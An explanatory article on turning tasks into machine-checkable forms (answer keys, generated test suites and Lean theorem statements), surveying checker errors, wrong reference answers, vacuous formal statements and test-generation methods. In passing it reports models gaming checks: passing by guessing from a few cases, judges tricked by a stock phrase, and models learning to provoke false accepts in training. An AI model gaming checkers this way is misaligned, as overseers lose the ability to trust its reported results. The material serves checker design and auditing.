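# Making tasks machine-checkable: formal statements, generated tests and comparable answers

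## What it means to make a task machine-checkable

A task is machine-checkable when a computer program can decide whether a proposed solution is right, without a person judging each case. Sudoku is machine-checkable as it stands, because a program can apply its rules directly to a completed grid. Most tasks are stated in ordinary language (prove this theorem, write a program that sorts these invoices, find the current in this circuit), and someone has to rewrite them before a program can check a solution. Developers rewrite thousands of tasks this way to build benchmarks, which are collections of test problems for comparing AI systems. They also do it for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that rewards a model whenever an automatic checker passes its output.

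A person or a model first converts an informal task into a checkable form: an answer key, a suite of tests, or a theorem statement in a formal language. A solver, which may be a student, a search program or a language model, then produces a solution. A checker tests the solution against the checkable form and returns pass or fail. Depending on the form, the checker is a program that compares two answers, a program that runs code on test inputs, or a proof assistant such as Lean, in which people write theorems and proofs for a computer to check. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined these steps in benchmarks for theorem-proving models and found faults both before and after the solver's step, starting with the source problems. One problem in ProverBench, a set of 325 Lean problems, gives the general solution of an equation with two variables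 swapped, so an exact translation of the problem states a false claim.

People make tasks machine-checkable because they hope that checking will stay easier than solving. If it does, they can use an easy, reliable check to supervise a solver whose work nobody could read in full. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its proof runs to hundreds of pages, but its statement is short, and once both are in Lean a person has to verify only the statement. Reading the work itself is a poor substitute. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that AI tools already write code faster than people can review it, and handing the review to another model helps less than one might expect. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked eight language models to look for errors in 237 step-numbered solutions to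 hard physics questions. Without the correct answers, the models averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.637, where blind guessing scores 0.5.

Converting a task saves work only if the conversion itself takes little work and seldom goes wrong. Miranda grants that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all, but maintains that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof. The essay offers no measurement of this, and Fermat's theorem is a favorable example, because its statement needs only whole numbers and powers, while much of modern mathematics needs many definitions before one can state anything. Lahiri is less optimistic. Only the user can say whether a specification (a general condition that every output of a program must meet) is the right one, because the intention it has to match exists only in the user's head. The value of all these methods therefore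 depends on whether conversion removes the difficulty of supervision or only moves it into the conversion step.

### Wrong verdicts

A *false accept* is a wrong solution that the checker passes, and a *false reject* is a right solution that it fails. "Right" and "wrong" refer here to the original informal task. If an answer key contains a misprint, for example, a comparer that works perfectly can still falsely reject every right answer.

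A formal statement or specification is *faithful* when it means the same as its informal source. No proof assistant can test for this, because the source is in ordinary language. An unfaithful statement may be too weak, so solvers can pass without doing what the task requires, or too strong or false, so good solutions fail.

In the literature, "unsound" can mean prone to false rejects or prone to false accepts. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it rejects no valid program and "complete" if it rejects the incorrect ones, so an unsound specification produces false rejects. Logicians call a proof checker unsound if it accepts proofs of false theorems, so an unsound checker produces false accepts.

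The three forms differ in how much a pass settles.

| Form | The solver submits | A pass certifies | A pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | a number, expression or short phrase | the submission matches the key under the comparer's rules | whether the key is right, and how the solver got there |
| Test suite | a program | the program gave the expected output on the listed inputs | all other inputs, and whether the expected outputs are right |
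| Formal statement | a proof in the formal language | the statement follows from the system's axioms and definitions | whether the statement is faithful |

### One theorem, converted three ways

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². For example, 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². Hailperin (2011), in *An Example Inductive Proof for MCS-236*, proves this for students by splitting off the last term, the nth odd number, which is 2n − 1. If the first n − 1 odd numbers add up to (n − 1)², then adding 2n − 1 gives n² − 2n + 1 + 2n − 1, which is n².

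The quickest way to make the task machine-checkable is to ask for a number, such as the sum of the first 50 odd numbers. The checker then only has to compare the solver's answer with 2500, and comparing two integers is about as reliable as any computation. But the task no longer requires a proof. A solver can add up the first one, two and three odd numbers, guess that the first n sum to n², put in 50 and pass. Accepting that solution is correct if the task was to find the number, but it is a false accept if the task was to prove the theorem, because the solution contains no proof.

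Models do this in practice. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), annotators classified the ways a small model, trained on final answers alone, reached right answers by bad reasoning. In 21 of the 131 instances, the model checked a few cases and declared a universal rule. In an example similar to the odd-numbers task, the solver tests n = 1, 2, 3, sees that n² + n is even, and concludes that it always is. Of the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, 154 reached the correct answer, and 24 of those contained a false step, counting any false claim in the working whether or not the result depended on it. Giving the certified answer to the models that searched for errors made them better at flagging solutions with wrong answers, but there was no evidence that it helped them find the faulty arguments behind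 right ones.

The number question can also have a wrong key. Suppose whoever prepares the key misreads "the first 50 odd numbers" as "the odd numbers up to 50". There are 25 of those, and they sum to 625, so every solver who answers 2500 fails and a solver who makes the same mistake passes. Even prominent benchmarks contain wrong keys. Yeadon and colleagues found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible among 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. In other questions, the key was only one of several reasonable answers. For example, a problem on metal fatigue needed a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The key assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

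Tests require a different rewriting, because a theorem is not a program. The task becomes: write a function f that takes n and returns the sum of the first n odd numbers. A careless suite might contain two tests, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 4. The formula 3n − 2 passes both. At n = 3 it gives 7, where the right value is 9, so a third test exposes it. But the formula n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) passes all three tests and then gives 22 instead of 16 at n = 4, and the same trick defeats any finite list. (Three values would settle the matter if one already knew that f was a polynomial of degree two or less. Tests do not supply that knowledge.)

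A better suite gets its expected values from a test oracle, a source of the correct output for each input. Here the oracle is a slow program that adds the odd numbers one at a time, and the suite compares results for every n from 0 to 1,000 and for some much larger values. This would catch any plausible mistake in a short formula, though a program built to fit the tests might still pass. A suite can also reject a correct program, for example by requiring an error message for f(−3) when the task doesn't include that case. Even a flawless suite doesn't check the original theorem, because a program that loops through the odd numbers and adds them up passes every test without using n².

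### The same theorem in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which one can also write mathematics. A theorem in Lean has a *statement*, which fixes the claim, and a *proof*. A faithful statement of the odd-numbers theorem looks like this:

```
theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2
```

The Lean statement is that, for every natural number n, the sum of 2i + 1 over i in `range n` equals n². Here `range n` means the numbers 0, 1, …, n − 1, so the terms are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 2n − 1. *A Formal Proof That the Sum of the First n Odd Naturals* (2026), a two-page note whose byline names an automated pipeline, has the same statement with different names. Its proof is a few lines long and uses the same induction as the classroom proof.

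The person or program that finds such a proof may be wrong. Lean therefore reduces every finished proof to a term in a small core language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that term against the statement. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this with cryptography, where a verifier checks a certificate without trusting whoever produced it. According to the notes, the search for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, because a proof counts only once the kernel accepts it. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's core, adds that the proof can be exported in this reduced form, so a separate checker can verify it without relying on the rest of the system.

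Kernels are programs too, and they have bugs. According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the July update fixed a flaw that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any theorem, including false ones. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they wrongly accept, then by how few valid ones they wrongly reject. These false accepts and false rejects are the checker's own errors, separate from those caused by a bad statement.

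Copying the classroom formula can produce a false statement. That formula writes the terms as 2i − 1 and starts at i = 1, so a translator might put `2 * i - 1` inside the sum and leave `range n` as it was, which starts the sum at i = 0. The first term is then 2 · 0 − 1, which Lean evaluates to 0 because subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* gives 8 − 20 = 0 as an example. For n = 3 the terms are 0, 1 and 3, which add up to 4. In general, for n of at least 1, the sum is (n − 1)², the total of the first n − 1 odd numbers, so the theorem is false. Summing from i = 1 to i = n would fix the statement. Moving to the integers would not, because the first term would then be −1 and the sum n² − 2n.

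Lean reports no error in the false version because it is a well-formed claim. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025) notes that an automatic translation into a formal language can compile without being correct. The false version has no valid proof, so every solver fails, even one that has a correct proof of the theorem the translator intended. To spot the mistake, a reader needs to know where `range` begins and how subtraction behaves, and neither fact appears in the line. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2021), which preserves discussions among Lean users, someone with a working proof of the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n had read the statement as a sum up to n + 1 and asked which numbers `range` covers.

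One extra assumption can cause the opposite failure. If the statement also assumes `(h : n < 0)`, it becomes trivially true, because no natural number is below zero. It then has a one-line proof, which the kernel correctly accepts. With the same assumption, the kernel would also accept a proof of the false version with 2i − 1, or of a version in which the sum equals n² + 7. Such a statement is *vacuous*, meaning that its assumptions cannot all hold, so anything follows from them.

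Contradictory assumptions can be harder to notice than n < 0. An earlier version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, described a number N as the smallest period of a sequence by assuming that no smaller number was a period. The smaller numbers included 0, which is a period of every sequence under the definition in use, so the assumptions contradicted each other and the problem became trivial. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks over 13 released variants of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and found 398 defects that a machine could certify, including false statements and vacuous ones. The variants overlap, so the total may count the same defect several times.

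Better proof checking does not catch errors in the theorem statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks, from the tick marks in the editor to a sandbox with an independent checker, meant for proofs from a hostile source. Human error in the theorem statement is still among the risks that remain after the strictest check.

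## Reducing a problem to an answer that a program can compare

An answer key is usually the easiest of the three checkable forms to make, and the checker only has to decide whether two answers are the same. The work has five steps. Someone recasts the task so that it has one answer, then obtains a reference answer. After a solver responds, the checker extracts the final answer, normalises its notation (removing stray spaces, for example) and tests whether the result equals the reference. Every step can cause a right answer to fail, and most can also cause a wrong one to pass.

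### Recasting the task

Some tasks already have an answer that a program can compare. One question in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems for testing language models, describes a pirate searching seven islands, each with a 1/5 chance of holding treasure, and asks for the probability that exactly four of them do. Any complete solution ends in one number. To convert a proof task, which has no such final answer, someone has to choose a number or symbol that a solver would ordinarily find on the way to the proof.

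Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, did this for inequalities. Their benchmark, IneqMath, replaces "prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b" with one of two questions. In a bound question, the solver has to find the largest constant C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds, and the key is 2. In a relation question, the solver has to choose the symbol that belongs between a + b and 2√(ab), from ≤, ≥, =, <, > and "none of the above", and the key is ≥. More generally, for two expressions f and g on a domain D, with g always positive, the answer to a lower-bound question is

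C* = sup { C : f(x) ≥ C·g(x) for all x in D }

Small changes in wording can leave such a question without a single right answer. With > in place of ≥, every constant below 2 would work in the example, but 2 itself would fail whenever a = b, so there would be no largest constant. If a question asks how a² + 1 relates to a, both > and ≥ are true for every real a, so it has to ask for the strongest true relation. People therefore need to review recast questions. For IneqMath's 1,252 training problems, language models rephrased proof problems from two textbooks and human experts corrected the results. For the 200 test problems, Sheng and colleagues commissioned new ones from medallists of International Mathematical Olympiad standard and kept only those that a second group of experts unanimously confirmed.

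Even a well-posed bound question is easier than the proof it replaces. One of the training problems asks for the largest C such that

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²)

is at least C for all real a, b and c. The key is 3√2/2. A solver can simply assume that the smallest value occurs where all three variables equal some number t. The expression then becomes 3√(t² + (1 − t)²), which is smallest at t = 1/2, where it equals 3√2/2. The solver passes without ever showing that no unequal a, b and c do better, which is what the proof is for.

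To find out how often this happens, Sheng and colleagues used four more model judges to check the solutions, each for one kind of flaw: generalising from toy cases, logical gaps, unjustified numerical approximations, or calculation errors. A solution counted as correct only if its final answer was right and it passed all four checks. Across 29 models, this stricter rule lowered accuracy by up to 65.5 percentage points. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, and o3 levelled off at around 31% however long it was allowed to reason. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

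The judges make mistakes too. On a development set, the judge for calculation errors agreed with human labels only 71% of the time, and the other three agreed 91% to 96% of the time. But even if every disagreement had been a sound solution wrongly failed, those rates would explain a drop of at most 46 points. The gap is also much wider than the one Yeadon and colleagues found in physics questions. Those questions asked for an answer in the first place, whereas IneqMath's answers stand in for proofs. When the goal is a proof, Lean can keep both the answer and the proof by using a statement with a slot that the solver fills with an answer and then has to justify.

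Free-text tasks, such as writing advice or an essay, have no number that a program can extract and compare. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) proposes showing the model a better and a worse response to the same prompt and asking which is better. The checker gives a reward of 1 if the model picks the better response and 0 otherwise. In preliminary experiments, training on these questions alone improved the model's performance on open-ended tasks.

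The checker is reliable here, but the answer key is only as accurate as the earlier judgment about which response was better, and random guessing passes half the time. The question also tests choosing between texts, which is a different skill from writing one. A fill-in question, which removes a word or figure from a reference text and asks the solver to restore it, is much harder to guess, but several completions may be right. If the missing words are "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" should also pass, but a string comparison would fail it.

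### Obtaining the reference answer

A reference answer can come from a textbook, from an expert who solves the problem, or from a program that computes it. Textbook answers are cheap, but they carry over misprints and may already be in a model's training data. Experts cost more, and a program helps only with problems whose answers it can compute directly, such as the one about the pirate's islands. Some researchers use no outside source and instead take the answer that a model gives most often over many attempts at the same question.

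*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors in training, describes one study of this last method in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, yet 92% of the verdicts were. A wrong answer rarely matches a wrong key, so a checker with a wrong key still correctly fails most wrong answers, but it also fails the right ones. A high overall rate of correct verdicts can therefore hide a very poor key, particularly when the solver is weak and most of its answers are wrong.

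Other published datasets besides Humanity's Last Exam also have wrong keys. Gupta and Joshi report a study designed to build deliberately bad keys from a model's wrong answers. Of those "wrong" answers, 16.4% were right, because the reference answer was incomplete or the comparison had failed. In a sample of text-to-SQL problems, which ask for a database query that answers a question in plain English, 62% had annotation errors.

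To find wrong answer keys, someone has to solve the problems again. It makes sense to start with questions on which several strong solvers agree on an answer that differs from the key. Agreement alone isn't enough to change the key, because models share mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on 73% of the questions in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition.

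### Extracting and normalising the answer

A language model's response to the pirate question may run to a page, but the checker needs only the number given as the answer. The usual method is to tell the model to put its final result inside a box, using a command in the typesetting language LaTeX. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a checker that takes the last box in the response. This is simple and predictable, but it marks a right answer wrong if the model left it outside a box. The alternative is to take the last number in the text, which works without a box but easily picks up the wrong number. From "The probability is 0.028672, or about 3%", it would extract 3. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

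Next, the checker strips out differences in notation that have no mathematical meaning, such as a trailing period, a dollar sign or extra spaces. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how well widely used checkers do this. Xin rewrote each of 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change its value, then tested whether four checker configurations matched the rewritten answers to the originals. Any failure to match was a false reject, so no person had to adjudicate. The configurations were a string normaliser derived from the DeepSeek-Math project; a three-stage program that compares answers as strings, then as numbers, then algebraically; and two settings of Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library.

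| Configuration | Equal rewrites accepted | Inputs that got a verdict | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | spaces and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Three-stage program | 87.3% | 87.3% | unreduced fractions, which it could not parse (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% | spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% | spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

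Two settings of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Most of the failures had nothing to do with mathematics. For example, Math-Verify would accept an expression but reject it when a period was added at the end. The string normaliser handled spaces and punctuation much better, but it rejected 35.1% of rewritten square roots, while Math-Verify's LaTeX setting rejected 0.2%. Cleaning up the string before passing it to Math-Verify should remove most of the LaTeX setting's failures, and Xin considers this fix largely trivial.

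Error rates in use would differ from these percentages because models don't produce Xin's rewrites in equal proportions. Xin also scored each configuration only on the forms it is meant to handle, so the four were not tested on quite the same set. About 40% of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%, and the three-stage program does slightly better than the string normaliser.

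Normalising answers too much causes errors. If a program deletes all spaces, the mixed number "1 1/2" becomes "11/2", which is 5.5 instead of 1.5. It is safer to remove only characters that have no meaning in the problem's answer format, and to state that format in the question.

### Deciding whether two answers are equal

The reference answer to the pirate question is 448/15625. There are 35 ways to choose the four islands, each with probability (1/5)⁴(4/5)³ = 64/78125, and 35 × 64/78125 reduces to 448/15625. In a record that Cai and colleagues published, a model solved the problem correctly and answered 0.028672. This is exactly equal to 448/15625, since multiplying the top and bottom by 64 gives 28672/1000000.

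String comparison rejects a correct answer if it is written differently from the reference answer, but it almost never accepts a wrong one. It suits multiple-choice letters, whole numbers and questions that specify the form of the answer, such as "give a fraction in lowest terms".

A program that converts both answers to exact fractions would accept 0.028672, and Math-Verify accepted it. Cai and colleagues' rule checker rejected it, although they describe the checker as testing numerical and rational equality. Their small model judge, a language model that decides whether a solution is right, also rejected it.

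Exact comparison can reject an answer only because the solver rounded it. If the key is 1/3 and the solver writes 0.33333, the numbers differ, but most people would want the answer to pass. Checkers therefore allow a tolerance, often a relative one, meaning a fixed fraction of the key. With a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, 0.33333 passes and 0.333 fails.

The same rule accepts wrong answers when the key is a large whole number. An answer that is off by one passes whenever the key is 10,000 or more, because 1 is then at most a ten-thousandth of the key. The sum of the first 99 odd numbers is 9,801, and 9,802 fails because the difference is slightly over the limit. The sum of the first 100 is 10,000, and 10,001 passes. For a key of one million, anything within 100 passes. Xin found this in the three-stage program, which accepted all of the off-by-one answers to keys of 10,000 or more and none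 of those to smaller keys. The other three configurations accepted none at any size.

The program's false-accept rate averaged 16.0% over the 1,287 cases, but that figure depends on how many large keys the test included. The error might never occur in a benchmark of school arithmetic but could occur constantly in one of counting problems. The fix is to compare whole numbers exactly and allow tolerance only for keys that are measurements or rounded values.

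Algebraic answers need another method. A checker can use a computer algebra system to see that 1/√2 equals √2/2, or that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1. The system subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. When it succeeds, the verdict is trustworthy, but it often can't read the input. Xin's three-stage program, which ends with such a system, was right whenever it gave a verdict on an equal rewrite, but it crashed or failed to parse the other 12.7% of these rewrites, including all the sets and unreduced fractions. Counting these failures as wrong answers produces false rejects, while leaving them out gives the checker a misleadingly perfect score.

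A model judge can read answers in any form, including sentences, odd notation and units, but it costs more to run than a rule checker and its mistakes are harder to predict. Cai and colleagues compared the two on one model's responses to the 500 problems of MATH-500. Their rule checker made 52 false rejects and no false accepts, while the model judge made 81 false rejects and 168 false accepts.

These counts are out of all 500 responses, which understates the error rates. The same model scored 52.0% on MATH-500 in another of the paper's tests. If about that many responses were right, the rule checker marked a fifth of the right answers wrong, and the judge accepted around 70% of the wrong ones. The judge accepted one response in which the model had miscopied the question and then printed an empty box over and over. The problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50.

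This comparison is weaker evidence against model judges in general than it looks. According to the paper, the judge saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, so it had to assess the mathematics itself. The final-answer judge in IneqMath has the much easier task of comparing an answer with a key, and it matched the human labels on every development solution. Cai and colleagues also don't explain how they determined which responses were correct.

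Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey do find that model judges tend to accept wrong responses too often. Putting a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in a response raised the average false-accept rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o, both now old models. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a model built to score mathematical solutions, which accepted 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Rule checkers err more consistently, by rejecting right answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of the right answers.

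Because the rule checker's passes are so dependable, many developers run it first and use a model to recheck only the answers it rejects. Cai and colleagues did this with TinyV, a small judge that passed 93% of the right answers and 3% of the wrong ones in a sample of the rule checker's rejections. On 500 responses, 260 of them right, those rates would cut false rejects from 52 to about 4 but add about 7 false accepts. With a judge as lenient as the one in the MATH-500 comparison, the same arrangement would let through all 168 false accepts. The choice of judge matters more than the arrangement, especially in training, where a model can learn to provoke false accepts.

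### Auditing an answer checker before use

Xin's method works for any checker, and it needs no graphics processors and no human labels for most of the cases. One takes the benchmark's own keys and generates three kinds of variant. For the key 10,000, they might look like this:

| Kind of variant | Examples | What an unexpected verdict means |
|---|---|---|
| Same value, in a form the checker claims to handle | 10000, "10000." and 100² | a rejection is a false reject |
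| Different value | 10001, 9999, −10000 and an empty answer | an acceptance is a false accept |
| Depends on the task's rules | 10⁴, "10000 ways", the answer still inside its box | the rules need to settle the matter |

Checkers differ by design on the last row, and their documentation seldom mentions it. In Xin's audit, acceptance of answers still inside a box ranged from 0% to 75.1% across the four configurations, and acceptance of scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100%. Results should be broken down by kind of rewrite and by size of key, since an average would have hidden the threshold at 10,000. Crashes and time-outs should be counted separately, because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have rejected them all.

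Testing a checker on rewritten keys doesn't show whether it can extract answers from real responses, and it can't reveal a wrong key, because every variant starts from that key. To find extraction errors and wrong keys, people have to label a sample of actual responses, which should include both passes and fails. Cai and colleagues' basic procedure re-examines only the answers that the rule checker rejected, so it can estimate false rejects but not false accepts. In a later experiment they sampled both. Sample size also matters. If a checker makes no false accepts on 240 wrong answers, its true false-accept rate could still be a little over 1%, since the upper 95% limit after zero errors in n trials is roughly 3/n.

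Published scores should be accompanied by the checker's name, version and extraction settings, and the software it ran on. Xin had to pin one parsing component to a single version because its behaviour differed between versions. The labelled sample should come from the solver whose answers the checker will grade, and should be renewed when that solver changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, caught 68% of a weak solver's wrong answers and 17% of a stronger solver's.

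## Generating tests for programs

Whoever makes a test suite has to choose inputs that will expose wrong programs and work out the right output for each one.

Test generation methods are most advanced in competitive programming, where programs must be fast as well as correct. Platforms such as Codeforces keep their tests private, so researchers generate new ones. Because the platforms have already judged huge numbers of submissions, researchers can compare a new suite's verdicts with the official ones.

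*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that shows most of the difficulties. The input is a tree of n nodes linked to a single root, and every link has a length. The program has to add up every node's distance to the root.

### Keeping the inputs legal

A legal input for this problem has exactly n − 1 links, connects every node to the root and keeps every length within the stated limits. If a test contains a loop, a correct program may crash or run forever and be wrongly rejected, because its author was entitled to assume a tree. To prevent such false rejects, the makers of a test suite write a *validator*, a program that checks whether an input obeys the rules of the problem.

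DeepMind released the CodeContests dataset with its program-writing system, AlphaCode. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues reported that 62% of the programs that passed the problems' original tests were wrong. The figure fell to 4% after they added tests by making random changes to existing inputs. But random changes often break a problem's rules. In *CodeContests+* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues used validators to check 1.18 million of the added tests against those rules and found that only 67.1% were legal. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the test suite rejected at least 90% of both the right and the wrong programs. They attribute this to illegal inputs and the lack of any way to accept more than one right output.

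Language models can write validators but make mistakes. Wang and colleagues run each problem's sample inputs through the validator, which catches validators that are too strict, but they found no automatic way to detect validators that miss a rule. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a model write 40 trial inputs, 10 that are legal and 30 that narrowly break a rule, such as a tree with one link too many. The model then writes three validators, and *AutoCode* keeps the one that classifies the most trial inputs correctly. If the model misreads a rule, though, the trial inputs and the validators may share the misreading.

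Some rules can take any program a very long time to check. For example, a problem may promise that a network contains a route visiting every node exactly once. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) used human experts when the model couldn't write a working validator or output checker, which they say happened in fewer than 5% of cases.

### Choosing inputs that expose wrong programs

Suppose the tree can have up to 100,000 nodes and each link can be up to 1,000 long. A good suite would mix four kinds of input:

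- **Small exhaustive inputs:** every tree with up to five nodes, including the root alone, for which the answer is 0.
- **Random inputs:** trees of many sizes in which each new node attaches to a randomly chosen earlier node.
- **Extreme inputs:** trees of the maximum size with every length at its maximum.
- **Adversarial inputs:** shapes meant to defeat a particular mistake, such as a chain, in which each node hangs from the one before.

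The obvious program walks from each node up to the root, adding lengths. In a random tree of 100,000 nodes, a node is only about 11 links from the root on average, so the program needs about 1.1 million additions and finishes quickly. In a chain of the same size, it needs about 5 billion and runs out of time. Another common mistake is to store the total in a 32-bit integer, which can hold values up to about 2.1 billion. The random tree's total is about 550 million, which fits, so the mistake goes unnoticed. A chain in which every length is 1,000 has a total of about 5 trillion, so it exposes both faults.

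A model can't reliably write out a tree of 100,000 nodes, so researchers ask it for a program that generates one. He and colleagues get ten small inputs directly from the model and the rest from generator programs. When a problem's answers fall into categories such as "yes" and "no", they use a separate generator for each category. Otherwise nearly all random inputs might have the answer "no", and a program that always printed "no" would pass. They also ask the model to describe flawed solutions and then write generators for inputs that would make those solutions fail.

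Generating tests for simpler tasks takes less care. HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python exercises, originally had only a few tests for each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, largely by altering existing inputs while keeping their types (a list of numbers stays a list of numbers). This works well when almost any value of the right type is a legal input, but badly for competition problems, where a random change to a tree usually produces something that isn't a tree.

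### Why more random tests are not enough

If a bug shows on a fraction p of random inputs, it survives n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs that expose the bug | Survives 100 tests | Survives 1,000 tests | Survives 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

If a bug shows on a fraction p of random inputs, about 3/p random tests give a 95% chance of catching it. That means 300 tests for a bug that shows on 1% of inputs and 3,000 for one that shows on 0.1%. Many bugs are far rarer. For example, a bug may show only when a tree is a chain. If each new node picks its parent at random from the existing nodes, a ten-node tree is a chain once in 362,880 attempts (9 × 8 × … × 1), and a 20-node tree about once in 10¹⁷.

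Some programs compare long strings by comparing short numbers computed from them, called hashes. Two random strings almost never have the same hash, but someone who knows the formula can construct a pair that does. Shi and colleagues wrote a generator for such pairs. It applied to only about 0.4% of submissions, but it broke all of those.

Wang and colleagues found that extra random tests can add little. They released a suite averaging 25 tests per problem and larger suites, averaging up to 98, made by rerunning the same generators with new random seeds. Compared with the original CodeContests, the smallest suite judged both correct and incorrect programs accurately on over 80% more problems, and the largest did so on almost twice as many. Quadrupling the number of tests therefore increased that number of problems by only about a tenth.

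Shi and colleagues gave a model a wrong program that had passed the CodeContests+ tests and asked for an input that would break it. Adding the successful inputs to the tests raised the share of wrong programs rejected from 86% to 96% on problems with a single right output, and from 84% to 96% on problems with several. The programs they attacked seem to come from the same collection as those used to score the tests, so the gain may be smaller on new wrong programs.

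Finding such inputs takes reasoning about the program. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded on 65% of the targets with reasoning on and 24% with it off. Programs that are merely slow are especially hard to expose. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), GPT-4.1, now an old model, scored 42.0% on programs that gave wrong answers and 20.9% on those that exceeded the time limit.

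Test authors who have no collection of wrong programs can make some, called *mutants*, by deliberately breaking a correct one. They might change < to ≤, start a loop one step late or delete the check for an empty input. If a mutant passes the whole suite, either the change didn't affect the program's behaviour or the suite lacks an input that would reveal it. In the second case, the author knows which mistake the next test should catch, whereas more random tests would mostly use inputs that both versions handle correctly.

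### Working out the expected outputs

The safest test oracle is a solution that people already trust. He et al. run up to eight human-written solutions on every input and, when two agree on more than 90% of the inputs, take the expected outputs from that agreement. But two solutions can share a bug, and a solution that passed the official tests may still fail on an input those tests lacked. Many tasks also have no trusted solution. Even among the competition problems He et al. collected, only 68% came with one.

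For a new problem, a model can write two programs, a fast one and a slow one that tries every possibility. The slow one is less likely to be wrong because it needs no clever idea, but it can check only inputs small enough for it to finish. Zhou and colleagues used this method on problems invented by a model, and kept a problem only if the two programs agreed on every test that the slow one could complete. The filter removed 27% of the problems and raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. If the 27% refers to all the problems, out of every 100 the filter removed about 10 with wrong solutions and 17 with correct ones, and kept about 4 with wrong solutions.

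Another option is to sample many solutions from a model, run them all and take the most common output as the expected one. This works if the samples make different mistakes. But if most samples for the tree problem use a 32-bit total, those samples all print the same wrong number for the long chain, because the overflow is predictable. The suite would then reject a program that handled the total correctly. An ambiguous problem statement can have the same effect if most samples misread it in the same way.

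The weakest oracle is a model that predicts the output without running anything. Small error rates add up quickly, because a single wrong expected output makes a suite reject correct programs. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a suite of 50 tests is error-free with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. About four in ten suites would therefore reject every correct program. Adding tests reduces false accepts but increases false rejects, unless the oracle is almost perfect.

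### When several outputs are right

Some problems have more than one right output for the same input. Wang and colleagues use the example of ordering tasks so that each comes after the tasks it depends on. If C depends on A and B, then both A, B, C and B, A, C are right. With n independent tasks, all n! orders are right, which is too many to store unless n is small. Such problems need a *special checker*, a program that reads the input and the output and decides whether the output is acceptable. Here it would check that every task appears exactly once and that no task comes before one it depends on. Like a specification, the checker tests a general condition instead of comparing the output with a stored one.

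He and colleagues found that 25.4% of their problems needed special judging, because simply comparing output text would reject correct programs. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues reported that solutions listed as correct failed the tests on 35 of 122 CodeContests problems. The lack of special checkers is one likely reason.

A special checker can be too strict or too loose. Shi and colleagues had a model attack each checker with plausible wrong outputs and unusual correct ones, and repaired the checker whenever it misjudged one. On problems with several correct outputs, this raised the share of correct programs accepted from 95.5% to 96.6% and the share of wrong programs rejected from 82.1% to 84.0%. For a few problems, checking an output is nearly as hard as solving the problem, for example when the checker has to decide whether two networks have the same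 structure.

### How accurate the generated suites are

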